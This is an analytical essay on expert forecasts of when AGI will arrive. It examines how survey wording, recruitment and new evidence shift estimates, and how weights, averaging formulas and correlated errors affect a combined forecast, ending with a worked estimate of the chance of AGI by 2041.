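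All of the recent scores come from one unusually fast period. Anyone who habitually expected rapid progress would have scored well between 2024 and 2026, whatever their reasons, but would have done badly in the 1960s. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects failed forecasts, includes Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's 1958 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Simon and Newell were among the leading AI researchers of their time, so a ranking made in 1985 would probably have put AI experts near the bottom. These examples show that being close to the technology hasn't always made forecasts more accurate, but the archive can't show how often insiders were right because it contains only predictions that failed or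 are still open.

Two studies have directly examined whether people with better short-run records hold different long-run views. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of long-term risks to humanity. Those estimates involve the same kind of extrapolation from a few years to many decades as AGI dates do, though they measure risk rather than timing.

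Epoch AI made a more relevant comparison, dividing the 421 enthusiasts into those who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later. The first group made more aggressive benchmark forecasts, but the two groups were about equally accurate, with the second very slightly ahead. Since nine in ten of all respondents expected HLMI by 2040, we can learn little from this comparison about people who expect it around 2060. Within the range covered, how well someone predicted 2025 was no guide to whether their HLMI date was credible.

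## How much of the spread each cause explains

Since short-run accuracy doesn't settle which group's AGI date to trust, it matters how far apart the groups really are and how much of the distance has other causes. Studies report these effects in years, percentages and regression coefficients, but dividing the longer wait by the shorter one puts them all on one scale. In 2023 Grace and colleagues found a median wait of 93 years for machines that could do every occupation (FAOL) and 24 years for machines that could do every task (HLMI), so the ratio is

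93 / 24 = 3.9

Ratios suit these forecasts better than differences in years, because people seem to lengthen or shorten a whole timeline by a similar factor. The gap between FAOL and HLMI was 69 years at the median but only ten years at the 10% point, where FAOL was 14 years away and HLMI was 4. The ratios were similar, at 3.9 and 3.5. However, the ratio between two fixed dates grows as they approach. Forecasts of 2047 and 2050 have a ratio of 1.1 in 2026, but would have a ratio of 1.4 if people still held them in 2040.

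### The measured ratios

| What differs | Longer wait | Shorter wait | Ratio | How the two sides were formed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every occupation or every task, 2023 | 93 years | 24 years | 3.9 | Random assignment |
| Naming a year or a probability, 2023 | 34 | 17 | 2.0 | Random assignment |
| Naming a year or a probability, 2019 | – | – | 1.8 | Random assignment |
| First degree in North America or Asia, 2016 | 74 | 30 | 2.5 | Existing groups |
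| General AI conferences or one on human-level AI, 2018 | – | – | 1.4 to 2.2 | Existing groups, adjusted for job, region and gender |
| AI authors or news readers, 2017 | 44 | 22 | 2.0 | Existing groups |
| Superforecasters or experts, 2022 | 38 | 24 | 1.6 | Existing groups |
| Slowest or fastest of Müller and Bostrom's four groups, 2012–13 | 37 | 27 | 1.4 | Existing groups |
| Experts or superforecasters, 2026 | 24 | 21 | 1.1 | Existing groups |

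The 2019 ratio for question format comes from the regression table in *Forecasting AI Progress*, where the logarithmic coefficient is −0.570, so the ratio is e^0.570, or 1.8. (Taking the published 57% at face value would give 2.3.) With a standard error of 0.195 on the coefficient, the data are compatible with ratios from about 1.2 to 2.6. The effect would not remain significant after the paper's correction for multiple comparisons, but it is unlikely to be a fluke, since ESPAI found the same effect in three rounds.

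Only the first three ratios measure the effect of a single known cause, the questionnaire. Each of the others also includes any other differences between the two groups. When superforecasters and experts answered the same question, their forecast waits differed by a factor of 1.6 at most, which is less than the effect of either wording experiment in 2023. Wording alone could explain a factor of three between two headline estimates, but nothing in the table suggests that profession alone could.

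The method of merging answers seems to matter less for the median. Zhang and colleagues recalculated the 2016 ESPAI forecast by taking the median of the parameters of people's curves, where the original team had averaged the curves themselves. The date moved from 2061 to 2058, a ratio of 1.1. The high rating for medians in the reanalysis published by AI Impacts applies to the whole curve. Zhang and colleagues also found that their method made the curve steeper while barely moving its midpoint, so the choice matters more to someone quoting the 10% or 90% year. (The reanalysis puts very low confidence in medians being an improvement.)

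Nobody has randomly varied who ends up on a survey's list, so the ratio for recruitment has not been measured directly. For a survey with a public recruitment rule, such as ESPAI, the low end of a defensible range is about 1.1. Removing the few respondents who had thought a great deal about HLMI would lower the merged forecast for 2047 by at most about four percentage points, which would delay a median 24 years away by perhaps two to four years. The high end is about 2.2, the largest gap between the conference on human-level AI and the general ones. This is probably too high for recruitment alone, since people at the specialist conference may also have known things that justified earlier dates. Neither figure includes the effect of who chooses a career in AI, which could bias every sample of AI researchers in the same direction.

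### What seeing more evidence does

Repeated surveys give some idea of how much new evidence moves a forecast. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the median forecast for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. Measured from 2023, the wait shrank from 37 years to 24, a factor of about 1.5. The wait for FAOL shrank by about the same factor, from 141 years to 93. So did the wait for a 10% chance of HLMI, from 6 years to 4, though rounding matters with numbers that small.

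Grace and colleagues asked about 32 narrower tasks in both years, nearly all of them less than ten years off. The predicted dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. If respondents had simply decided that AI was advancing 1.5 times as fast as they used to think, these dates should have shifted in proportion. A task six years away would have been nine years away on the old view, a change of three years.

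Something besides the measured pace of progress may therefore have moved the distant dates. Between the two surveys, ChatGPT was launched, two open letters on AI safety were widely publicised, and governments first took a serious interest in regulating AI. Researchers could have moved their HLMI estimates earlier because of what the new models could do, or because respected colleagues had started to talk as if HLMI were close, and the factor of 1.5 includes both effects. The wider sample is a less likely explanation, as it barely changed the answers.

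Over the previous six years, the HLMI date had moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060, so researchers' forecasts don't shift at a steady annual rate in response to events.

Zhang and colleagues were the first to put the question to the same people twice. In 2019 they wrote to all 352 respondents from the 2016 ESPAI. Of the 84 who replied, 49 could be matched to their earlier answers. Their median estimate moved from 2062 to 2076. Counted from 2019, this lengthened the wait from 43 years to 57, a factor of 1.3. The change was not statistically significant overall, and it depended on the question format. Among people who gave probabilities for fixed years, a shift as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Those who gave years for fixed probabilities showed no sign of a shift (p = 0.86).

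HLMI dates can be only loosely tied to evidence. The researchers contacted for the first time in 2019 expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, whereas the 2016 respondents had said 2059. The 2019 group also put top performance in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, 29 years earlier. Yet their date for human-level AI was two years later than the 2016 date for HLMI, even though human-level AI had the easier definition. Zhang and colleagues also found no significant correlation between individuals' dates for specific milestones and their dates for human-level AI. Many respondents apparently didn't base the long-range date on the short-range ones, so it is unclear how progress on particular tasks would have affected it.

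LEAP has a larger group of people who answered twice, though not about the date of AGI. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters gave probabilities for how important a technology AI would be by 2040, on the scale where 8 is a technology of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the average expected level:

| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
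|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 would result if the average expert moved 20 percentage points of probability up one level. The gap between experts and superforecasters narrowed from 0.36 to 0.17, while the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81.

Two of the groups converged over those nine months while the third fell further behind. The superforecasters may have had more to correct, since Todd found that they had underestimated recent progress more than AI experts had. They may also have been influenced by the experts, because the institute published the first round of answers in November 2025 and any panellist could have read them by the following spring. Such influence would bring the two groups' forecasts closer together without making either more accurate.

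Panellists did not all move the same way over the nine months, despite living through the same AI news. About 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than a level, and 11% fell by more than a level, meaning they now expected much less of AI.

People who share a method converge more easily. In August 2026 even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, gave only an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. When Lifland and colleagues all moved their estimates to 2027 in November, the time left until his forecast date fell by roughly half. But these six people work together and use the same model, so they knew in advance what a speed-up of that size would mean. Forecasters without a shared model can each fit a new result into the view they already had. Sarma and colleagues write that people with similar training, in the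 same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

### Disagreement between people and between headlines

LEAP's data also allow a direct estimate of how much disagreement there is to explain. On most of its questions, panellists give low, median and high forecasts, which show how unsure each of them is. Murphy and colleagues combined these forecasts into a single distribution for each question. Across all such questions in the first three waves, 49% of the variation in these distributions came from the uncertainty of individual experts and 51% from disagreement between them.

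The principle behind such a split is that

total variance = average of each person's variance + variance of people's central forecasts

Suppose three experts expect some milestone in 20, 30 and 40 years, each with a standard deviation of 8 years. The average individual variance, which measures uncertainty, is 8², or 64. The variance of the central forecasts, which measures disagreement, is (10² + 0² + 10²)/3, or about 67. The total is 131, of which 49% is uncertainty and 51% disagreement, as in LEAP. If the three talked until they all settled on 30 years, the standard deviation of their combined forecast would fall only from 11.4 years to 8, because each of them would still be unsure.

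Disagreement between experts can in turn be divided into differences between professions and differences within them. Suppose two of LEAP's four professions average a third of a standard deviation higher than the other two, a gap small enough that the panel's comparison could have missed it. Each profession's average is then a sixth of a standard deviation from the overall average, so the variance between professions is (1/6)², or 1/36, of the variance within them. Profession would account for less than 3% of the disagreement between experts and about 1.4% of the total variation. Economists and computer scientists can therefore have nearly identical averages while the members of each profession disagree widely. However, LEAP's split comes from questions on topics such as electricity use and benchmark scores, and the proportions could be different for AGI dates.

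Question format also explains very little of the disagreement between individuals, even though it nearly doubles the headline wait. In the 2019 survey, 289 people answered in one format or the other. With two groups of about equal size, the standard error of the difference is roughly 2σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of individual answers, so

σ ≈ 0.195 × √289 / 2 = 1.7

on the logarithmic scale. A typical respondent was therefore a factor of about five away from the middle (e^1.7 = 5.5). Each format moved answers by only half of 0.570 from the overall average, and (0.285)² is about 3% of the total variance.

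The ratio table is little help in explaining why two individual researchers disagree. Averaging hundreds of people's answers cancels most of their personal differences but keeps the effect of anything that influenced all of them in the same direction. Question wording can therefore account for most of the difference between two surveys while hardly mattering in a disagreement between two colleagues.

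### Hyperion's 87 years again

The contrast between Hyperion's 87 years and the AI researchers' dates looks like a large difference between groups. The fairest comparison is with the 2022 ESPAI, because both came before ChatGPT. Its median wait for HLMI was 37 years, which makes the ratio 2.4. Against the 2023 survey it would be 3.6. Both organisations questioned AI experts, but nearly everything else differed:

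| | Hyperion, 2021 | ESPAI, 2022 | Probable effect on Hyperion's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was asked | "Noted" experts chosen by the firm | Authors from two conferences | Unknown |
| Milestone | AGI, described as trusted with life-and-death decisions | Every task, ignoring adoption | Later |
| People who say "never" | Left out | Kept | Earlier |
| Summary | Mean of the answers | Median of a merged curve | Slightly later |
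| Disruption to science | No known instruction | Respondents assume none | Later, if they considered it |
| Question format | Not published | Half named years, half probabilities | Unknown |

Using a mean probably explains only a little of the gap. Without the outlier at 150 years, the ratio would still be 1.9 to 2.2 if between five and ten believers answered. The milestone could easily account for all of the gap. The median wait for FAOL in the same ESPAI round was 142 years, and Hyperion's experts look like the optimists by comparison, with a wait only 0.6 times as long. Because the difference between the groups changes direction when the comparison switches from tasks to occupations, it can't support any conclusion about them.

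### Why the causes can't be added up

It would be convenient to say that wording explains, for instance, half of such a gap and profession a fifth. This isn't possible when the effect of one cause depends on another. Consider two invented groups, each forecasting an easy milestone and a hard one:

| | Easy milestone | Hard milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10 years | 20 years |
| Group B | 12 years | 60 years |

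If a journalist compares group A's date for an easy milestone with group B's date for a hard one and finds a gap of 50 years, the share due to each cause depends on which you change first. Changing the milestone first attributes 10 years to the milestone and 40 to the group. Changing the group first attributes 2 years to the group and 48 to the milestone. Both calculations are correct. Using ratios doesn't remove the ambiguity, since the group's effect is a factor of 3 in the first order and 1.2 in the second.

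In the real surveys, too, the effect of one factor depends on another. In 2016, respondents with first degrees from North America and those with first degrees from Asia gave forecasts that differed by a factor of 2.5 for HLMI but only 1.04 for truck driving, so the effect of region depends on the milestone. The effect of the milestone depends on the year, since FAOL was forecast to be 2.7 times as far away as HLMI in 2016 and 3.9 times in 2023. In Zhang and colleagues' repeat survey, whether people seemed to have changed their minds since 2016 depended on the question format.

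Multiplying the ratios in the table would therefore be a mistake, even when they come from experiments. If the milestone and the question format acted independently in 2023, someone asked about occupations at fixed years should predict a wait about eight times as long (3.9 × 2.0) as someone asked about tasks at fixed probabilities. Grace and colleagues randomised both and published the anonymised answers, so anyone can check whether this holds. Survey organisers can't assign profession or region. The nearest substitute is to randomise the wording within each group and see whether the gap between the groups changes.

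## Combining forecasts from different groups

Someone planning for AGI may want a single forecast that draws on all these groups. Combining their forecasts requires several choices that are rarely reported with the result. The most important is usually how much weight to give each group.

### From answers to a curve

In the 2023 ESPAI, the median respondent asked for the number of years until HLMI gave 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 for 50% and 50 for 90%. Other respondents gave probabilities for fixed years. The organisers fitted a curve to each person's three points, which converted both kinds of answer into a probability for every year, so they could average the curves.

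Tom Adamczewski's 2024 reanalysis for AI Impacts tested both steps. The organisers had used gamma curves, which have two adjustable parameters, so they can pass through two points but not usually three. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years of the survey, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, raising the odds from 9 to 1 to thousands to one. Adamczewski judged that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor, but the merged forecast barely changed when he used flexible curves that pass through all three points. Most of the original fits were acceptable, though he says he doesn't fully understand why the bad ones matter so little.

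For the second step, an analyst can average either the probabilities at each year or the years at each probability. A mean of years is useless here because the mean time to a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, while the median was 20. Medians avoid this problem and produce the same curve whether they are taken over probabilities or years.

For every milestone Adamczewski plotted, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it. Most respondents gave full automation of labour (FAOL) a very low chance by 2040, but a minority gave it a high one, which raises the mean but not the median. For 2080 to 2100, the forecasts form one cluster near 0% and another near 100%. The mean then falls between the clusters and matches hardly anyone's view, while the median depends on which cluster is slightly larger.

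He also merged the answers about tasks and occupations, which the organisers had kept apart:

| Curve | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, every task (HLMI) | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Published, every occupation (FAOL) | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, both questions | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His median is 26 years later than the well-known 2047 estimate, mostly because he included the answers about occupations. When he analyzed the questions separately, his methods gave medians very close to the published ones.

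To merge the questions, he also had to choose weights. In the survey, 1,714 people had forecast HLMI and 774 had forecast FAOL, and he resampled the smaller set so that each question counted for half. With straight lines drawn between the published points, an equal average of the two original curves reaches 50% in about 2081, but counting every answer once would bring that forward to about 2068. The 13-year difference is entirely due to how many people the organisers chose to ask each question.

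The forum post *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* discusses the reanalysis and offers a bet to people whose timelines are much shorter than the median expert's. Its title is fair to readers who had heard only the 2047 estimate, but the 2073 estimate also depends on a judgement about weights. Adamczewski would rather people quoted the 20% and 80% years than any single date. He also shows that respondents disagreed widely, with the middle half giving automation by 2048 anything from a 1% to a 60% chance.

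### Who counts for how much

The same problem arises whenever groups differ in size. Suppose 60 people in group A give AGI a 60% chance by 2040, and 300 people in group B give it 20%. If the groups count equally, the combined forecast is 40%. If every person counts equally, it is

(60 × 60% + 300 × 20%) / 360 ≈ 27%

Another common method takes the geometric mean of the groups' odds instead of averaging their probabilities. Group A's odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and group B's are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The geometric mean is √(1.5 × 0.25), or 0.61, which converts to a probability of 0.61/1.61, or 38%.

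| Weights | Mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each group equally | 40% | 38% |
| Each person equally | 27% | 25% |

Changing the weights moves the combined forecast by 13 points, compared with about two points for changing the formula. If the organiser had recruited 300 people from group A and 60 from group B, weighting each person equally would have given 53%, without anyone changing their forecast. A pooled median can be worse. With the original group sizes, if everyone within each group agreed, the median of all 360 answers would be 20% whatever group A forecast.

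Any "expert median" from a mixed sample, such as Müller and Bostrom's 2040, partly reflects how many people of each kind the recruiters found. LEAP weights its four professions equally, so its combined forecast doesn't depend on how many people were recruited from each, but it still depends on which professions the organisers chose to include.

The formula matters more when some forecasts are extreme. In Adamczewski's example, one person gives 10% and another gives 1%, so the mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the mean only falls to 5.05%, while the geometric mean falls to 1.0%. This sensitivity is useful if the second person has good grounds for such a low number. But many ESPAI respondents answered 0% or 100%, and a single 0% among ordinary answers makes the geometric mean zero, so he couldn't use the method on that survey. It can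 work on smaller sets of forecasts. While updating Epoch AI's review of the timelines literature, Atkinson used the geometric mean of odds to merge one set of individual AGI forecasts and got a median of 2043, with results close to those of the original method.

Averaging also assumes that forecasters have much the same evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin that is equally likely to have any bias. Two forecasters have each seen one flip come up heads, and each gives a two-thirds chance of heads next time. If they watched the same flip, two-thirds is right. If they watched different flips, they have seen two heads between them and the right answer is three-quarters, but any average of their forecasts is still two-thirds. The usual remedy is extremising, or pushing the combined forecast away from 50%.

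There is a good case for extremising, or moving an averaged probability closer to 0 or 1, on ordinary yes-or-no questions. According to *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017), a plain average of probabilities is typically not extreme enough. But AGI forecasters mostly read the same papers and look at the same benchmarks, so they share much of their evidence. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, adds that if forecasters are overconfident and think alike, their average may be overconfident too. Extremising would then make the overconfidence worse.

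### Shared mistakes

Group B is five times as large, but size alone is not enough reason to trust it more. A larger sample reduces only the error that differs from person to person. If everyone makes the same wrong assumption about computing power, asking another thousand people won't reveal it.

Suppose each person's forecast has an error with variance s², and any two people's errors have correlation r. The variance of the average of n forecasts combines n individual variances with n(n − 1) shared terms of size rs²:

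[ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

As n grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero but r does not change. If r = 0.3, the variance for the 2,778 participants in the 2023 ESPAI is about 0.3s². The average forecast of three or four people with completely independent errors would have about the same variance.

| People asked | Equivalent independent people, r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
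| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 2,778 | 97 | 10 | 3.3 |

The equivalent number of independent sources can never exceed 1/r, a limit that *Think More or Read More?* (2026) calls the "classical correlation ceiling". *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) had already shown that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each extra source can fall very quickly.

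The 0.3 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured r for AGI forecasts. We can't estimate it from a single survey, because a shared error moves all the answers together and leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Wide disagreement among respondents therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors cancel out. Suppose a survey's answers have a standard deviation of 20 years. With 2,778 people, the usual formula gives a standard error of 20/√2,778, or about five months. But the spread of answers includes only the unshared part of the error, s²(1 − r). If r is 0.3, s² is 400/0.7, or 571, and the real standard error is √(571 × 0.3), or about 13 years.

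Publishing forecasts can make them more correlated. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites research in which people's predictions became more alike after they saw one another's, which could make the crowd less accurate. AGI forecasters regularly see one another's predictions.

Including a second profession can reduce error more than surveying more people from the first. If each person's error has variance s² and errors correlate at 0.3 within a group, averaging that group can't bring the variance below 0.3s², however many people it includes. Averaging two large groups of this kind equally, with a correlation of only 0.1 between them, brings the variance down to about 0.2s², the same as averaging five independent people.

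Under the same assumptions, and if neither group is biased, the combined forecast is most precise when group A gets 49% of the weight and group B gets 51%. Weighting by group size would give them 17% and 83%. Group B's 300 members make its average only slightly more reliable, because most of the error in each group's average is shared among its members.

### Four ways to weight the groups

Equal weights are a sensible default when the groups are reasonably large and nobody knows which is better. They also have a good record elsewhere. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* quotes an earlier conclusion that simple averages "seem to work as well as or better than fancier combining methods". Their main weakness is that the result depends on how the analyst defines the groups. If an analyst splits group A into university researchers and company researchers, and each new group says 60%,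 the equal average rises from 40% to 47%.

Weighting forecasters by measured accuracy should work better when they have answered many similar questions whose outcomes are known. For AGI, there are too few such questions to settle the weights. The four AI results from the 2022 tournament favour experts over superforecasters by anywhere from 3:1 to 65:1, depending on how independent the results are. In the same tournament, AI specialists gave a 46% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 20.5%. Equal weights produce a combined forecast of 33%, 3:1 weights produce 40%, and 65:1 weights produce 46%. Accuracy would also be a poor basis for choosing between early and late timelines, since Epoch AI found that people with early timelines and people with late ones forecast 2025 about equally well.

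A third option is to give each group the part of the question it knows best. This is the best method for a question about social change, where neither group knows enough alone. AI researchers could forecast when machines will be able to do most jobs, and economists could forecast how quickly firms would then use them. If researchers give a 50% chance that such machines exist by 2040, and economists give a 40% chance that firms would then be using them for most work by 2050, the chance of both is 20%. The total chance of widespread use by 2050 is higher, because multiplying the two numbers leaves out machines that arrive later, such as in 2042, and might still spread in time. Simple multiplication also ignores any link between the two parts, and they may be linked if machines good enough to arrive early would also be easier to adopt.

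Forecasts can also be reported separately for each group. 80,000 Hours lists the year by which each of five groups gave AGI a 25% chance, along with each group's strengths and weaknesses. The years run from 2026 for company leaders to 2047 for the 2022 superforecasters. After giving some weight to every group, 80,000 Hours concludes that experts consider AGI before 2030 a realistic possibility but many expect it much later. It compares this to 30% of experts saying that your aeroplane will explode, a minority view that would be a good reason to act but that a pooled median would conceal.

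Sarma and colleagues also prefer structured disagreement to consensus, because decision-makers need to know whether experts differ about facts, theories or values. But someone setting a budget still has to decide how much weight to give each group, and may pick the one they already agreed with. Publishing the separate forecasts alongside a pooled forecast and its weights makes that choice easier to notice.

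### Ten thousand predictions

In *AGI/Singularity*, a compilation on the AIMultiple website updated in November 2026, Dilmegani analyses 10,000 predictions and concludes that AGI will arrive between the late 2020s and early 2030s. Dilmegani also reports that most surveys give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by a date between 2047 and 2061. The conclusion is far closer to the page's forecasts from prediction markets and entrepreneurs than to its surveys of researchers.

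The page's chart uses a weighted average of the predictions made in each year within each category, but those predictions concern different milestones. Metaculus forecasters expect "weakly general" AI in 2028, an AI that passes a long Turing test in 2029, and the first general AI in 2033. A simple average of those dates would be 2030, which doesn't match the forecast for any of the three. The page also includes the 2018 conference survey's forecast for AI that can do 99% of paid tasks, and a market on whether OpenAI will achieve AGI by 2030.

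A summary of several surveys can leave out people who expect AGI never to arrive. An early 2024 version of AIMultiple's compilation *When will singularity happen?* stated that a majority of respondents in every survey expected the singularity before 2060. In a small 2019 survey it included, 45% expected it before 2060, 34% later and 21% never. The statement is true of that survey only if the people who answered "never" are excluded, which raises the share expecting it before 2060 to 45/79, or 57%.

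The 2024 version also reported the probabilities in Müller and Bostrom's poll as shares of participants. The median respondent gave AGI a 90% chance by 2075, but AIMultiple reported that 90% of participants thought AGI likely by then. It also gave the number of participants as 550, which is roughly the number invited rather than the number who replied.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* found that people who make public predictions about AI give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. An average of the two kinds of forecast therefore gets earlier as the share of public statements grows. Some of the public statements were hardly forecasts. The dataset lists 2040 for Patrick Winston, a former head of MIT's AI laboratory, but a reader pointed out that Winston had offered "20 years" as what he would say with a knife at his throat.

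The headline AGI estimate in Dilmegani's compilation, *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?*, moved from "before the end of the century" in early 2024 to around 2040 by May 2025, and to the late 2020s to early 2030s by November 2026. Forecasters shortened their timelines over those years, but the compilation's sources also changed, from five surveys with about 1,700 participants to 11 surveys, 18 individuals and 3,900 predictions from markets and forecasting sites. The headline alone doesn't show how much of the movement came from people changing their minds.

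The number of predictions also makes the combined forecast seem more reliable than it is. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026*, an article about an earlier version, reported that ten surveys had covered 5,288 researchers and experts. More than half of them came from one survey, the 2023 ESPAI. The article stated that this survey suggested AGI by 2040 "at the latest", but its respondents had given HLMI an even chance of arriving after 2047.

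### Combining forecasts for 2041

A more careful reader might start with a specific question, such as how likely AGI is by 2041, then choose one definition and discard forecasts for clearly different milestones, including Turing tests and "weakly general" AI. Two usable forecasts from 2026 come from LEAP's experts and Samotsvety. In January 2026, Samotsvety's eight forecasters gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2041, according to Dilmegani. The two groups' definitions may not match exactly. LEAP also asks when most panellists will agree that AGI exists, which could be a year or two after it arrives.

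The LEAP experts' conditional forecast has to be corrected to include people who doubt that AGI will ever arrive. That forecast was 25% by 2039 and 50% by 2050, and a straight line between those points gives 30% by 2041. Multiplying by the experts' 80% chance of AGI before 2100 gives 24%. If agreement takes two years, the same calculation should use the panel's figure for 2043, which gives 27%. Samotsvety's forecast needs no such correction because it reaches 90% only in 2164, and the remaining 10% covers AGI arriving later or never.

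Old surveys need to be updated or dropped, and there is no standard way to update them. The median wait for HLMI in ESPAI shrank by a factor of 1.5 between 2022 and 2023, after the median date had moved by only one year in the previous six. It is safer to drop the 2023 ESPAI and the 2022 tournament here. Even LEAP's answers are from spring 2026, before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. If events since then had shortened the experts' expected waits by another factor of 1.5, their 24% would rise to about 37%.

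Then the reader can vary the weights, starting from the uncorrected 24%:

| Groups and weights | Chance of AGI by 2041 |
|---|---|
| Each person equally (205 LEAP experts, 8 Samotsvety forecasters) | 25% |
| LEAP experts three times the weight of Samotsvety | 30% |
| Equal weights | 37% |
| Samotsvety three times the weight of LEAP experts | 43% |
| Equal weights, with company leaders added at an assumed 90% | 55% |

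The assumed 90% represents the forecasts of company leaders such as Demis Hassabis, who said in October 2026 that he expected AGI within two to three years. Including company leaders raises the equal-weight forecast by 18 percentage points, about the same as the gap between the lowest and highest of the other four results. A fair summary would give a 25% to 55% chance of AGI by 2041 and list the groups and weights used.
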